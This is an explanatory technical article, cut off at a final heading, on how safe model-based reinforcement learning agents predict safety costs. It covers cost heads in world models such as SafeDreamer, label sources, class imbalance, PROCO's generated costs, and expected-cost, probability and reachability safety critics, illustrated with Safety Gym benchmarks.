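# Learned cost and constraint-violation prediction heads in safe model-based reinforcement learning

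## Safety costs, world models and the constrained problem

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which is a number that the environment or a human labeller assigns to an unsafe step. Some agents learn to predict this cost before they incur it, using a world model and one or more smaller networks. The world model is a learned network that encodes observations into an internal state and predicts how actions change that state. The smaller networks predict danger from the internal state.

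Point is a simulated robot that drives on a flat floor with two controls, one for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards. For 1,000 time steps, its task is to reach a goal area that moves to a new random place each time the robot gets there. Circles on the floor mark hazards. The robot can drive through them, but every step inside a circle adds a cost of 1. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent for this task on camera images alone, with one view forwards and one to the rear. The agent has to infer from these images where the circles are and whether its next few steps will take it into one.

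### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual formal statement of the robot's problem is the constrained Markov decision process. In the version that Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give in *Safety-Gymnasium*, it consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, one or more cost functions with a threshold for each, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. With a single cost, two totals describe how a policy does:

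Jᴿ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]  and  Jᶜ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ cₜ ]

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, and E is the average over everything random in the environment and the policy. The problem is then to

maximise Jᴿ(π) subject to Jᶜ(π) ≤ b,

where b is the cost limit.

The limit applies to the average cost, so a robot can meet it and still have some episodes with very high costs. Suppose b is 25 and costs are not discounted. A robot that spends one episode in forty entirely inside a hazard, at a cost of 1,000, and incurs no cost in the other thirty-nine has an average cost of exactly 25, which meets the limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei mention stricter versions in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, including a limit on the probability that the total cost passes some value, a limit on the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, and a separate limit for every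 state.

Discounting also changes what b means. A robot that touches hazards on 25 evenly spaced steps in every 1,000 has an undiscounted cost of 25 per episode. With γ = 0.99 and an episode that never ends, its discounted cost is about 2.5. The theory mostly uses the discounted total and the benchmarks report the undiscounted one, so a limit chosen for one total cannot be used unchanged for the other.

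### Why not just subtract the cost from the reward?

The obvious alternative is a single score, reward minus w times cost, with some fixed penalty weight w. Invented numbers show the trouble with it. Let the robot earn 1 for each goal, and let it choose among three ways of spending an episode:

| Behaviour | Goals | Cost | Score, w = 0.05 | Score, w = 0.2 | Score, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
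| Straight through the hazards | 20 | 100 | 15 | 0 | −80 |
| Around them, with a few slips | 12 | 20 | 11 | 8 | −8 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best-scoring behavior is the reckless route at a penalty weight of 0.05 and doing nothing at a weight of 1. Careful driving scores best only at weights between 0.1 and 0.6, and the designer cannot work out that range from the safety requirement beforehand. If someone later doubles the reward per goal, the range becomes 0.2 to 1.2, and a weight of 0.15 that used to produce careful driving now makes the robot reckless. A cost limit of 25 makes careful driving the best option in both cases.

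Ray and colleagues raise two objections to the single score. The first is that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right weight before training, and a bad guess gives either an unsafe agent or one that may learn nothing. The second is that even a weight that eventually leads to a safe policy doesn't limit the harm the agent does while learning. They add that "don'ts" may transfer better than "dos". A cost for striking a human is relevant whatever the robot is building, but a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied their paper, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay is high enough, reckless driving can be profitable. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision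 rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

There is still a reasonable case for using a single reward. The reward hypothesis holds that a reward function can express everything we mean by goals and purposes, which would include avoiding hazards. Lagrangian methods, the standard way to solve the constrained problem, also train the agent on a penalised reward. They maximise reward minus λ times the excess of cost over the limit, raising λ when the cost is too high and lowering it when the cost is below the limit. The main difference is that the algorithm sets the penalty weight instead of the designer. A deeper criticism of the constrained approach is that somebody still has to specify the cost function, and if it leaves out a kind of harm, the constraint does nothing about that harm. Ray and colleagues correctly answer that people can teach a cost function by example,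 just as they can teach a reward function, but this does not remove the problem of specifying what we want.

There is little direct evidence. Huang and colleagues compared their constrained agent with one that learned from a penalised reward in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The constrained agent reached its destination in all ten test drives, with an average cost of 2.2 per episode, while the penalised agent reached it 72% of the time, with a cost of 14.1. But only the constrained agent had a world model, so the difference cannot be attributed to the constraint alone.

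### Inside a world model

Ray and colleagues point out that standard model-free agents, which learn a policy directly from fresh experience, must keep having accidents in order to learn about them. An agent with a world model can predict where an action leads, so it has less need to try it. It still needs some unsafe steps in its data to learn the cost.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, define a world model by its function. It turns the history of observations and actions into an internal state, and from that state and an action it predicts what comes next, which may include the next state, the next observation, the reward and the safety cost. The design behind most of the agents in this field is the recurrent state-space model, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the workhorse of modern world-model reinforcement learning.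 It first appeared in PlaNet, an agent that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) described in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, and it passed from there into the Dreamer agents. In DreamerV3, the version that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the parts are these:

- A sequence model updates a memory from the previous step: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), where a is the action.
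- An encoder combines that memory with the new observation xₜ, here a camera image, and draws a compact code: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ).
- A dynamics predictor guesses the same code from the memory alone: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ).
- Output heads read hₜ and zₜ together and predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image itself.

The latent state (hₜ, zₜ) is the model's summary of everything observed so far. The sequence model and the dynamics predictor together form the transition model. To build a safe agent from this world model, Huang and colleagues add a cost head, an output that predicts the cost at each step from the latent state. It learns from recorded costs much as the reward head learns from recorded rewards.

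The state combines a deterministic memory h with a random code z to avoid the weaknesses of using either alone. Hafner and colleagues argued in the PlaNet paper that a purely deterministic model can represent only one future, and that a planner easily exploits its mistakes. A purely random model has difficulty remembering anything for more than a few steps. For Point, h can carry the position of a hazard that is no longer in view, while z can represent uncertainty about whether there is a circle behind the next obstacle.

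All of these parts train together on stored experience. One loss term trains the heads to predict accurately. A second trains the dynamics predictor to match the code that the encoder produces from the image. A third, with a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict.

#### Corrected and predicted states

When a new image arrives, the encoder uses it to correct the latent state, giving the posterior zₜ. Without an image, the model has only the dynamics predictor's estimate, the prior ẑₜ. An imagined rollout starts from a corrected state, then repeatedly applies an action, updates the memory and draws the next ẑ, without any contact with the environment. Hafner and colleagues show that DreamerV3 can predict the next 45 frames of a maze or a walking robot from five images and a list of actions.

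Real costs exist only for steps the robot actually took. SafeDreamer therefore trains its cost head on states corrected by real observations, and the agent then applies it to predicted states. If the cost head misses a hazard, the error may come from the head itself or from the rollout it was given. Even a perfect cost head will assign a low cost to a rollout that wrongly drifts around a hazard.

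### Planning while acting, or training a policy beforehand

An agent can use imagined rollouts in two main ways.

PlaNet plans at decision time and has no policy network. At every step it samples a batch of candidate action sequences, rolls each one out in latent space, adds up the predicted rewards, and fits a new sampling distribution to the best candidates. It repeats this for several rounds, takes the first action of the resulting plan, observes what happens, and plans again. Because the heads take latent states as input, the planner doesn't need to generate images, which makes it practical to evaluate thousands of candidates per step. Planning still takes a lot of computation. SafeDreamer's planner, for example, samples 500 sequences of 15 steps in each of 6 rounds, or about 45,000 predicted steps per decision.

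DreamerV3 does this work in advance. It trains two further networks on imagined rollouts of 16 steps: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the reward beyond the end of the rollout. When the agent acts, it samples an action from the actor without any lookahead. This is far quicker, so Huang and colleagues also built a version of SafeDreamer along these lines for uses where planning is too slow.

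During planning, a bad cost prediction can change the robot's next action, but a new image at the following step gives the planner a chance to recover. When a policy is trained in imagination, the error goes into the policy's weights. Wang and colleagues note that such a policy can keep the biases of its imagined experience even though it no longer uses the model. They also warn that optimisation tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, which applies to both planning and imagined training.

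### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Much of the evidence on these agents comes from two related sets of simulated tasks. Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019 with three robots: Point, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo. Each robot has three tasks: reaching a target area (Goal), pressing the highlighted button (Button) and pushing a box to a target (Push). Level 0 of each task has no hazards, level 1 has some and level 2 has many. Three robots, three tasks and two levels with hazards make 18 constrained environments. The layout changes at random each episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe path.

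Ji and colleagues rebuilt and extended the suite in 2023 as Safety-Gymnasium. They added two robots (a racing car and a four-legged "ant"), running tasks with a speed limit, multi-agent tasks, and more realistic camera-only scenes such as a construction site and a racetrack. The main sources of cost across the two suites are:

| Element | What incurs a cost |
|---|---|
| Hazard (circle on the floor) | Entering it |
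| Vase (fragile object) | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar (fixed obstacle) | Touching it |
| Gremlin (moving object) | Touching it |
| Wrong button | Pressing it |
| Speed limit | Exceeding it |

By default, the cost is 1 for a step with any unsafe contact and 0 otherwise, so brushing against a vase counts the same as driving through the middle of a hazard. Not every object counts in every task. For example, the first Goal level contains a vase that the robot may hit without incurring a cost.

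Safety Gym episodes last 1,000 steps, and papers commonly report three measures. Episode reward and episode cost are undiscounted totals, averaged over test episodes. The cost rate is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of training steps, so it includes harm done before training produces the final policy. Ray and colleagues set a cost limit of 25 per episode, which corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025. They concede that the rate can hide instability, since a run that alternates between safe and dangerous phases can have the same rate as a steady one. Experimenters also choose the cost limit themselves, so "satisfies the constraint" can mean different things in different papers. Huang and colleagues used a much stricter limit of 2 in their camera tasks.

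In the first baselines, reducing constraint violations also greatly reduced reward. On average across the 18 environments, a Lagrangian version of PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, had 2.6% of ordinary PPO's excess over the cost limit and 24% of its reward, though it kept none of the reward on the Doggo tasks.

Those Doggo results show that a low cost doesn't always mean an algorithm has learned to do the task safely. In the harder Goal task for Doggo, Ji and colleagues report a reward of 42 and a cost of 123 for unconstrained PPO. Seven of the eight constrained algorithms they tested, none of which had a world model or a cost head, had a cost of exactly zero and a reward below 0.1. They incurred no cost because the robot starts each episode in a safe spot and barely moved.

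An agent can also be unsafe when its motion forecasts are accurate. Huang and colleagues ran a planner that used the true simulator instead of a learned model, which removed learned error from its forecasts of the robot's motion. It still struggled to stay safe in a Button task with moving obstacles. They attribute this to a planning horizon of only 15 steps and the lack of a safety critic, a network that estimates danger further ahead. Episode cost reflects the whole agent, including its policy, planner, horizon and whether it moves at all. None of the three benchmark measures shows how often the cost predictor is right.

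## What a cost head predicts and how it is trained

A cost head evaluates a single latent state, sₜ = (hₜ, zₜ), and its output does not include future states, so the agent has to run it on every predicted state of an imagined rollout and combine the results. Researchers train these heads to predict a numerical cost, the probability of a violation, or a signed margin, so an output of 0.3 means something different in each case.

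### Targets and losses

SafeDreamer's head predicts a numerical cost. In the objective that Huang and colleagues use to train the whole world model, the cost adds one term for each step:

−β ln C(cₜ | sₜ)

Here C(cₜ | sₜ) is the probability the head assigns to the recorded cost cₜ, so the loss falls as that probability rises. The weight β is 1, the same as for the reward and the image. If the head's distribution is a Gaussian with fixed variance, this term amounts to half the squared error, ½(cₜ − ĉₜ)², where ĉₜ is the predicted cost. The best prediction for a latent state is then the average cost over all the situations that share it.

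When the cost is always 0 or 1, that average is the probability of a violation, and a designer can train for the probability directly. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy,

−[ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ],

where y is 1 for a violation and p is the predicted probability. Squared error and cross-entropy have the same ideal answer here, but they penalise mistakes differently. Suppose the head gives a 1% chance to a step on which the robot hits a vase. Half the squared error is 0.49, and it can never pass 0.5 for a prediction between 0 and 1. The cross-entropy is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the prediction approaches zero. Confident missed harms therefore weigh much more in cross-entropy training.

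With a 0/1 cost, the cost limit can also be interpreted in terms of probability. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) describes the limit as a bound on the probability of visiting harmful states. Strictly, it bounds the expected number of unsafe steps, which is at least as large as the probability of one or more unsafe steps. This is informative only for limits below 1, so the usual limit of 25 does not restrict that probability.

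The signed margin comes from control theory, where engineers describe failure with a function ℓ that is negative inside the set of failed states and positive outside it. For a car and a round obstacle, the distance to the obstacle's edge will do. Nobody can write down such a function for sweets spilling out of a bag, so Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn it from labelled images. Their failure classifier minimises a two-sided hinge loss:

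L = (1/N_safe) Σ_safe max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + (1/N_fail) Σ_fail max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

A safe example adds nothing to the loss once its output is δ or higher, and a failure adds nothing once its output is −δ or lower. Without the margin δ, a network could output zero for every state and have zero loss without distinguishing safe states from failures. With a positive δ, that network has a loss of 2δ, and the loss reaches zero only when every safe example's output is at least 2δ above every failure's.

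The size of δ mostly sets the scale of the outputs, so anyone who sets a nonzero alarm threshold has to choose it relative to δ. Training does not push outputs beyond δ, so they do not measure distance from failure, and a state with an output of 3δ may be no further from failure than one with 2δ.

Numerical heads seldom output exactly zero. Huang and colleagues found that their trained models predicted small positive costs even in completely safe states. With a cost limit of zero, the planner might then reject every candidate plan, so they set the limit at 2. That limit is still strict because their planner scales the predicted cost of a short rollout up to a full episode. Over 1,000 steps, a limit of 2 corresponds to an average predicted cost of about 0.002 per step. In tasks with sensor readings instead of images, they bypassed the head, computed the cost from the world model's reconstructed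 readings, and set the limit to zero.

### Training the head with the world model or after it

The gradient of the cost prediction error gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. In SafeDreamer, the cost head trains together with the world model, and this gradient passes through the head into the encoder and sequence model that produce the latent state. This trains them to retain information in the latent state that distinguishes costly steps from harmless ones. Image reconstruction alone encourages this only weakly. One of SafeDreamer's racetrack images has 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, and a distant barrier may account for a few dozen of them. Omitting the barrier barely changes the reconstruction error, even though its presence can change the cost from 0 to 1.

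Letting the cost head's gradient into the world model has risks. The latent state adapts to the harms that someone chose to label, and labeling mistakes affect the dynamics model as well as the head. If the data contain only a few violations, the encoder may also learn accidental features of those images.

The alternative is to train the world model first, freeze its weights and then train the head, so that the gradient stops at the latent state. Nakamura and colleagues trained their failure classifier together with the world model in simulation. On a real robot arm, they trained it afterwards, as a two-layer network on features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder. With separate training, if the designer later adds a new kind of failure, only the small network needs retraining. But the head can use only information that the latent state already contains. If the encoder has discarded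 the level of coffee in a cup, the head cannot learn to predict a spill, however many labelled examples it is given.

The quality of the latent state also matters under joint training. Huang and colleagues report that the reconstruction loss and the size of the latent state greatly affected how far SafeDreamer could reduce its costs. A designer can also train the head alongside the model but block the head's gradient at the latent state. The head's loss then doesn't change the model, and no separate training stage is needed.

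### Where the labels come from

Labels are easiest to obtain in simulation. MetaDrive returns a cost of 1 when the car collides or leaves the road, and Huang and colleagues modified a racing game to return a cost whenever a wheel skids. Nakamura and colleagues used the simulator's exact block positions to label a block as fallen when it came within one radian (about 57 degrees) of lying flat, although the robot itself had only camera images and readings from its joints and gripper.

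Without a simulator, designers often write a rule based on sensor readings, such as a maximum speed. Even a simple rule can miss harmful events. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, checked such a rule for a simulated two-legged walker against 100 recorded speed violations. With the threshold 5% below the true limit, the rule still missed two violations, and at 10% below it missed one. This happened because the sensor gave the speed at the end of each step, and the walker could exceed the limit during the step and then slow down. They settled on a threshold 15% below the limit.

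People can also label failures by eye. For a real robot that had to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any, Nakamura and colleagues went through 1,300 recorded trajectories and marked the images that showed an apparent failure. They think vision-language models could do this labeling instead. These labels cover only failures visible in the images, so a Skittle that falls behind the bag goes unrecorded.

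#### Preferences with justifications

A person may find it easier to compare two clips than to score either one. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) built DROPJ, a method that uses such comparisons, for settings without a reward or cost function. They first trained a world model on 600 recorded episodes of a top-down game in which a car follows a random track. A person then drove inside the world model for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. The same person watched pairs of short clips from these drives, said whether each clip was safe, and chose the better one only if both were.

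The answers become a label μ for the first clip of each pair:

| Answer | μ |
|---|---|
| Only the first clip is safe | 1 |
| Both safe, first is better | 0.75 |
| Both unsafe, or both safe and equally good | 0.5 |
| Both safe, second is better | 0.25 |
| Only the second clip is safe | 0 |

A network predicts a reward for every step. If A and B are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ), and training minimises the cross-entropy between this chance and μ. At μ = 0.75, the loss is lowest when A exceeds B by ln 3, or about 1.1. At μ = 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing the unsafe clip's reward down, and safety answers outweigh answers about driving quality.

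The result is a single reward model that includes safety, with no separate cost head. The designer again has to choose a penalty weight, here by picking the values 0.75 and 1. The person's answers about safety could train a cost head, but each answer labels a whole clip of 20 steps without marking which steps were unsafe.

After 500 answers, which took a little over an hour, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences, whether those preferences excluded ties (p = 0.0036) or allowed them (p = 0.0215). It also earned less reward than the version with ties (p = 0.0058). These comparisons use ten test drives per method in one game.

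A second person judged the same 600 pairs of clips and agreed with the first much more about safety than about style. When both answered, they disagreed on 6 of the 293 pairs with at least one unsafe clip and on 22 of the 97 pairs where both clips were safe. They also skipped 172 pairs, partly because the world model had produced garbled images, so the agreement holds for the clearer cases. The method still worked when 60% of the answers about safe pairs were randomly changed, but it broke down once more than 15% of the answers about unsafe pairs were wrong.

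### Too few violations to learn from

Suppose 1% of the recorded steps are unsafe. A head that outputs 0.01 for every state has a mean squared error of only 0.0099, and a head that labels every state safe is right 99% of the time. Learning to tell unsafe states from safe ones can therefore reduce the error by at most 0.0099 and raise the accuracy by at most one percentage point.

The problem gets worse as the agent improves, because unsafe steps become rarer. SafeDreamer trains on batches of 64 sequences of 16 steps, or 1,024 steps. If the data came from a policy with an episode cost of 25, a batch would contain about 26 unsafe steps on average. At an episode cost of 2, the average would be only about two, and many batches would have none because contact with a hazard usually lasts several steps. Stored experience from the agent's early episodes helps because it contains more unsafe steps.

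One remedy is to give violations more weight, which the hinge loss above already does by averaging safe and failed examples separately. With 990 safe states and 10 failures, each failure counts 99 times as much as each safe state. This weighting causes more false alarms. If a latent state could be either safe or failed, the best output under this loss is negative whenever the chance of failure exceeds the share of failures in the data, which is 1% here. With an unweighted loss, the threshold would be 50%. The same weights in a cross-entropy loss would turn a true probability of 1% into an output of 50%, so a designer who needs real probabilities has to correct for the weights afterwards.

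Another remedy is to cause failures on purpose. Of the 1,300 Skittles trajectories, 1,000 were random movements, 150 were clean lifts and 150 were deliberate spills. The world model needed the spills as much as the classifier did, because an agent can avoid only outcomes its model can predict. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest staging harmless versions of dangerous events, such as stopping a car gently against foam barriers or having a robot drop plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. This is sensible, but plastic cups don't break, and a head trained without examples of broken porcelain may not detect it.

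### When nothing has gone wrong yet

More data would not help with every dangerous state. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one 28-step sequence, the arm hits the red blocks too hard, and they begin to tip at step 14. By then the arm can do nothing to keep them from falling, and they are down at step 28.

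The failure classifier marks only the last image as a failure. This is correct because its labels record whether a block has fallen, and at step 14 neither has. Reweighting, more labels or a larger network would not change this output. A planner could detect the danger by predicting 14 or more steps ahead and running the classifier on the result, but in a shorter rollout the classifier would label every state safe. Nakamura and colleagues trained a second network to predict the worst future margin, and it flagged step 14.

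### Generating costs without violations

When an operator stops a robot just before a collision, every recorded state is safe, including the last, from which the robot would otherwise have crashed. Recordings of careful operation contain many such states. Xue and colleagues call them safe but infeasible, and argue that offline algorithms, which learn from a fixed dataset without acting, wrongly treat them as harmless.

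The PROCO method starts with a written description of the danger. A large language model turns it into a short program that labels each state as safe or unsafe. The model is instructed to count states close to a violation as unsafe. The researchers then test the program, which must flag as unsafe all 100 known unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the safe data. If it fails, the language model receives the result and revises the program, up to ten times. In a box-pushing task, the written rule made it unsafe to be within 0.3 metres of a hazard. The first program used that distance and flagged only 2% of the safe data. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40%, and the third and final program used 0.45 metres.

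PROCO also learns a dynamics model from the safe data, using an ensemble of separately trained networks. It simulates a single step from recorded states with slightly randomised actions and keeps the results that the program classifies as unsafe. These simulated violations and the relabelled recordings train a safety critic, while the policy learns only from the original data. Widening the unsafe zone means that states bound to end in a violation are fewer steps from a labelled one, so the dynamics model has fewer steps in which to make errors.

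Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks after removing all unsafe data from the training sets. They added it to three existing offline algorithms, FISOR, CAPS and LSPC, and ran each combination with three random seeds. A policy counted as safe if its episode cost was at most 10. Rewards were scaled so that the lowest in the dataset was 0 and the highest was 1.

| Algorithm | Safe tasks, alone → with PROCO | Mean scaled cost | Mean scaled reward |
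|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 → 15 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 → 12 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 → 8 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

The large gain in safety comes with a large loss of reward. In 5 of the 15 tasks that FISOR passed with PROCO, its scaled reward was 0.03 or less, about as low as that of the worst recording in the dataset. Some of the safety gain probably comes from the agent doing very little, like the motionless robots in the Safety-Gymnasium baselines.

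Most parts of PROCO seem to matter. Without the instruction to be cautious, the mean scaled cost of FISOR with PROCO rose from 0.60 to 1.51, and without the rounds of feedback it rose to 1.45. Safety also fell markedly when the researchers left out the imagined steps and only relabelled the recordings. Longer rollouts made the navigation tasks less safe because the dynamics model was less accurate there.

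In 2022, As and colleagues suggested that an agent which knows beforehand how states map to costs might learn to be safe without ever violating a constraint. PROCO supports this in a restricted setting. Its prompts gave the language model the exact safety rule and the meaning of the sensor readings, so a person had already done the hard part of defining the harm. PROCO also works on sensor readings, where a condition such as "within 0.3 metres" is easy to program. Xue and colleagues leave camera images to future work.

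PROCO still helped when the data included some real violations. With 10% of the removed unsafe data restored, FISOR had a mean scaled cost of about 7 on its own and about 0.75 with PROCO. Leaving PROCO out became reasonable only when all of the unsafe data were restored, and then only for a designer willing to accept more violations in return for a higher reward.

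## From the next step's cost to long-run danger

A failure classifier misses states like the tipping red blocks at step 14, where nothing has fallen yet but the robot arm can no longer prevent the fall. To catch such states, an agent needs a safety critic, a network that takes one latent state, sometimes with a proposed action, and predicts danger over all the steps that follow. Researchers define that danger in three main ways, and whether a state counts as dangerous can depend on the definition.

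### Expected discounted cost

The most common safety critic predicts the total cost still to come, with later costs counting for less:

V(sₜ) = E[ cₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) ]

Here cₜ is the cost of the present step, V(sₜ₊₁) is the value of the next state, and γ is the discount factor. E averages over the policy's choice of action and the random part of the transition. This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the value of the next one. To train the critic, the algorithm adds the cost of one step to γ times the critic's own estimate for the next state, then moves V(sₜ) towards that sum. Using the critic's own estimate in this way is called bootstrapping, and it lets the critic learn from short stretches of experience instead of complete episodes.

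A world model can supply more than one step at a time. Huang and colleagues train SafeDreamer's cost critic on imagined rollouts of H = 15 steps, working backwards from the last:

Gₜ = ĉₜ + γ [ (1 − λ) V(sₜ₊₁) + λ Gₜ₊₁ ] for t < H, and G_H = V(s_H)

Gₜ is the critic's training target at step t, and ĉₜ is the cost head's prediction. The mixing weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the penalty weight in Lagrangian methods. At λ = 0, the target combines one predicted cost with the critic's estimate of later costs. At λ = 1, it adds up all the predicted costs in the rollout and uses the critic only for costs beyond it. SafeDreamer sets λ to 0.95, which puts about half the weight on the full-length sum and spreads the rest over shorter ones. This mixture is called TD(λ).

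Future costs are hard to fit because they are sparse and vary widely in size. SafeDreamer's critic therefore predicts probabilities over bins on a logarithmic scale, and the algorithm computes the value from those probabilities.

### Discounted probability of a violation

Some harms end the episode. For a robot that falls over, the useful quantity is the chance that it falls at all. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a critic for this chance as part of a method called SQRL, and Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, built on it. The Bellman equation is

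Q(sₜ, aₜ) = cₜ + (1 − cₜ) γ E[ Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) ]

where cₜ is 1 if the state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. In a violating state, the factor (1 − cₜ) removes everything that comes later, so the critic counts only the first violation. In any other state, the value is γ times the average value at the next step. The critic also takes the action as an input, which lets an agent compare several actions before it tries one.

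With γ = 1, Q is exactly the probability of a future violation. With a smaller γ, Q is lower, sometimes much lower. At γ = 0.99, a collision that is certain to happen in 300 steps has a value of only 0.05. Srinivasan and colleagues use the discount deliberately, to limit how far back a failure affects earlier states. When γ is below 1, an alarm threshold on Q reflects both how likely a violation is and how soon it comes.

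### The worst margin under the best effort

Neither critic so far can tell whether the agent could still escape. For that, control theorists use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which asks how close the agent would come to failure if it did everything it could to stay safe. With the signed margin ℓ, which is negative in failed states, the value is

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

where s′ is the state that follows action a. The maximum picks the action with the safest future, and the minimum keeps the worst margin met along the way. If V(s) is negative, the agent will fail whatever it does, even if ℓ is still positive, as it is for the tipping blocks.

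This equation has a defect as a training rule. Take a state where the agent can stay for ever with a margin of 1. Its value should be 1, but the equation reduces to V = min{1, V}, which holds for any number up to 1. A critic that starts at −5 would satisfy it perfectly and never improve. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use a discounted form from earlier work in control:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

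One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode stops and the present margin is the final result. Otherwise, the original rule applies. In the example, V = (1 − γ) + γ min{1, V} has the single solution V = 1, and each update shrinks the error by a factor of γ. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this shrinking, called a contraction, guarantees that bootstrapped learning converges to one value function. The guarantee applies only to the exact equation, so learning can still go wrong when a neural network approximates it.

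Discounting can cause errors here too. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable crash n steps ahead, where it becomes −1. The discounted value is then 1 − 2γⁿ. At γ = 0.99 this is positive when the crash is 69 or more steps away, so the critic would rate the state as safe even though the crash is unavoidable. Designers usually raise γ towards 1 during training, which brings the value closer to the true worst margin but weakens the contraction.

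Researchers also compute a reachability value for one particular policy by replacing the maximum with the action that the policy takes. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that the states safe under this policy are always a subset of those from which some policy could stay safe.

### Two situations, three answers

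In one example, a car is 4 metres from an obstacle. Under its current policy, it has a 0.2 probability of colliding three steps from now, which would cost 1 and end the episode. If it brakes now, its distance falls to 3, 2 and then 1 metre, where it stops. In another example, a robot's side is rubbing along a wall. The overlap is only a centimetre and looks harmless, but it costs 1 at each of ten steps, starting with the present one. In both examples, the margin is the distance in metres and γ is 0.99.

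| Safety critic | Possible collision | Ten-step scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted cost | 0.2 × 0.99³ = 0.194 | 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹ = 9.56 |
| Discounted probability of a violation | 0.2 × 0.99³ = 0.194 | 1 |
| Discounted reachability value (negative = unsafe) | 1.06 | −0.01 |

The scrape's expected cost is 49 times that of the possible collision, because the scrape is certain and lasts ten steps. This ranking is right if the designer considers a collision and one step of scraping equally bad. If a collision costs 100 instead, its expected cost becomes 19.4 and the order reverses. This critic suits a limit on total cost because it measures the same kind of total. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defends it, arguing that it includes both the size and the frequency of violations.

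The probability critic outputs 1 for the scrape whether it lasts one step or ten, and 0.194 for the possible collision whatever the collision's cost. This critic is useful for harms that should not happen even once, and it needs only yes-or-no labels, which Thananjeyan and colleagues consider easier to provide than graded costs. A designer can choose how much risk to accept by setting a threshold on the predicted probability. The possible collision would be allowed at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.05. Srinivasan and colleagues tried both thresholds in a simulated walk to a goal, where the direct route was a narrow bridge between two lava pits. The agent took the bridge at 0.2 and went the long way round at 0.05.

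The reachability critic's value for the car is safe, close to the 1 metre that would remain after braking. A safety system that can brake doesn't need to intervene yet. The value is useful for deciding when to take over, but it doesn't predict what the current policy will do, and without a takeover one car in five still crashes. For the scrape, the value is −0.01 however long the contact lasts. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that real safety problems are mostly about the worst moment rather than the total. That is reasonable for a crash but less so for wear, heat or a patient's radiation dose, where the damage depends on the total.

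*Iterative Reachability Estimation* combines the two ideas. Where the agent can avoid violations altogether, it must do so, and where it cannot, it tries to keep the summed cost low and return to safety if possible. The method relies on the fact that, when costs are never negative, a policy's expected cost is zero exactly when it never violates the constraint. So if the critics are exact and evaluate the same policy, they identify the same states as perfectly safe but score the others differently.

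#### When chance remains

Braking removed all of the car's risk. Suppose instead that the road is icy, and even with the best braking the car has a 0.2 probability of ending at a margin of −1 and a 0.8 probability of stopping at a margin of 1. In world models with random transitions, Nakamura and colleagues average the value over possible next states. Without discounting, the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, which is positive, so the critic labels the state safe despite a one-in-five chance of a crash. A positive reachability value therefore guarantees safety only when the transitions are deterministic. As more cautious alternatives to the average, Nakamura and colleagues mention a risk measure that concentrates on bad outcomes and the worst of several sampled transitions. Rao and colleagues add an adversary that picks the most harmful disturbance after seeing the agent's action.

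### Does a critic make a long planning horizon unnecessary?

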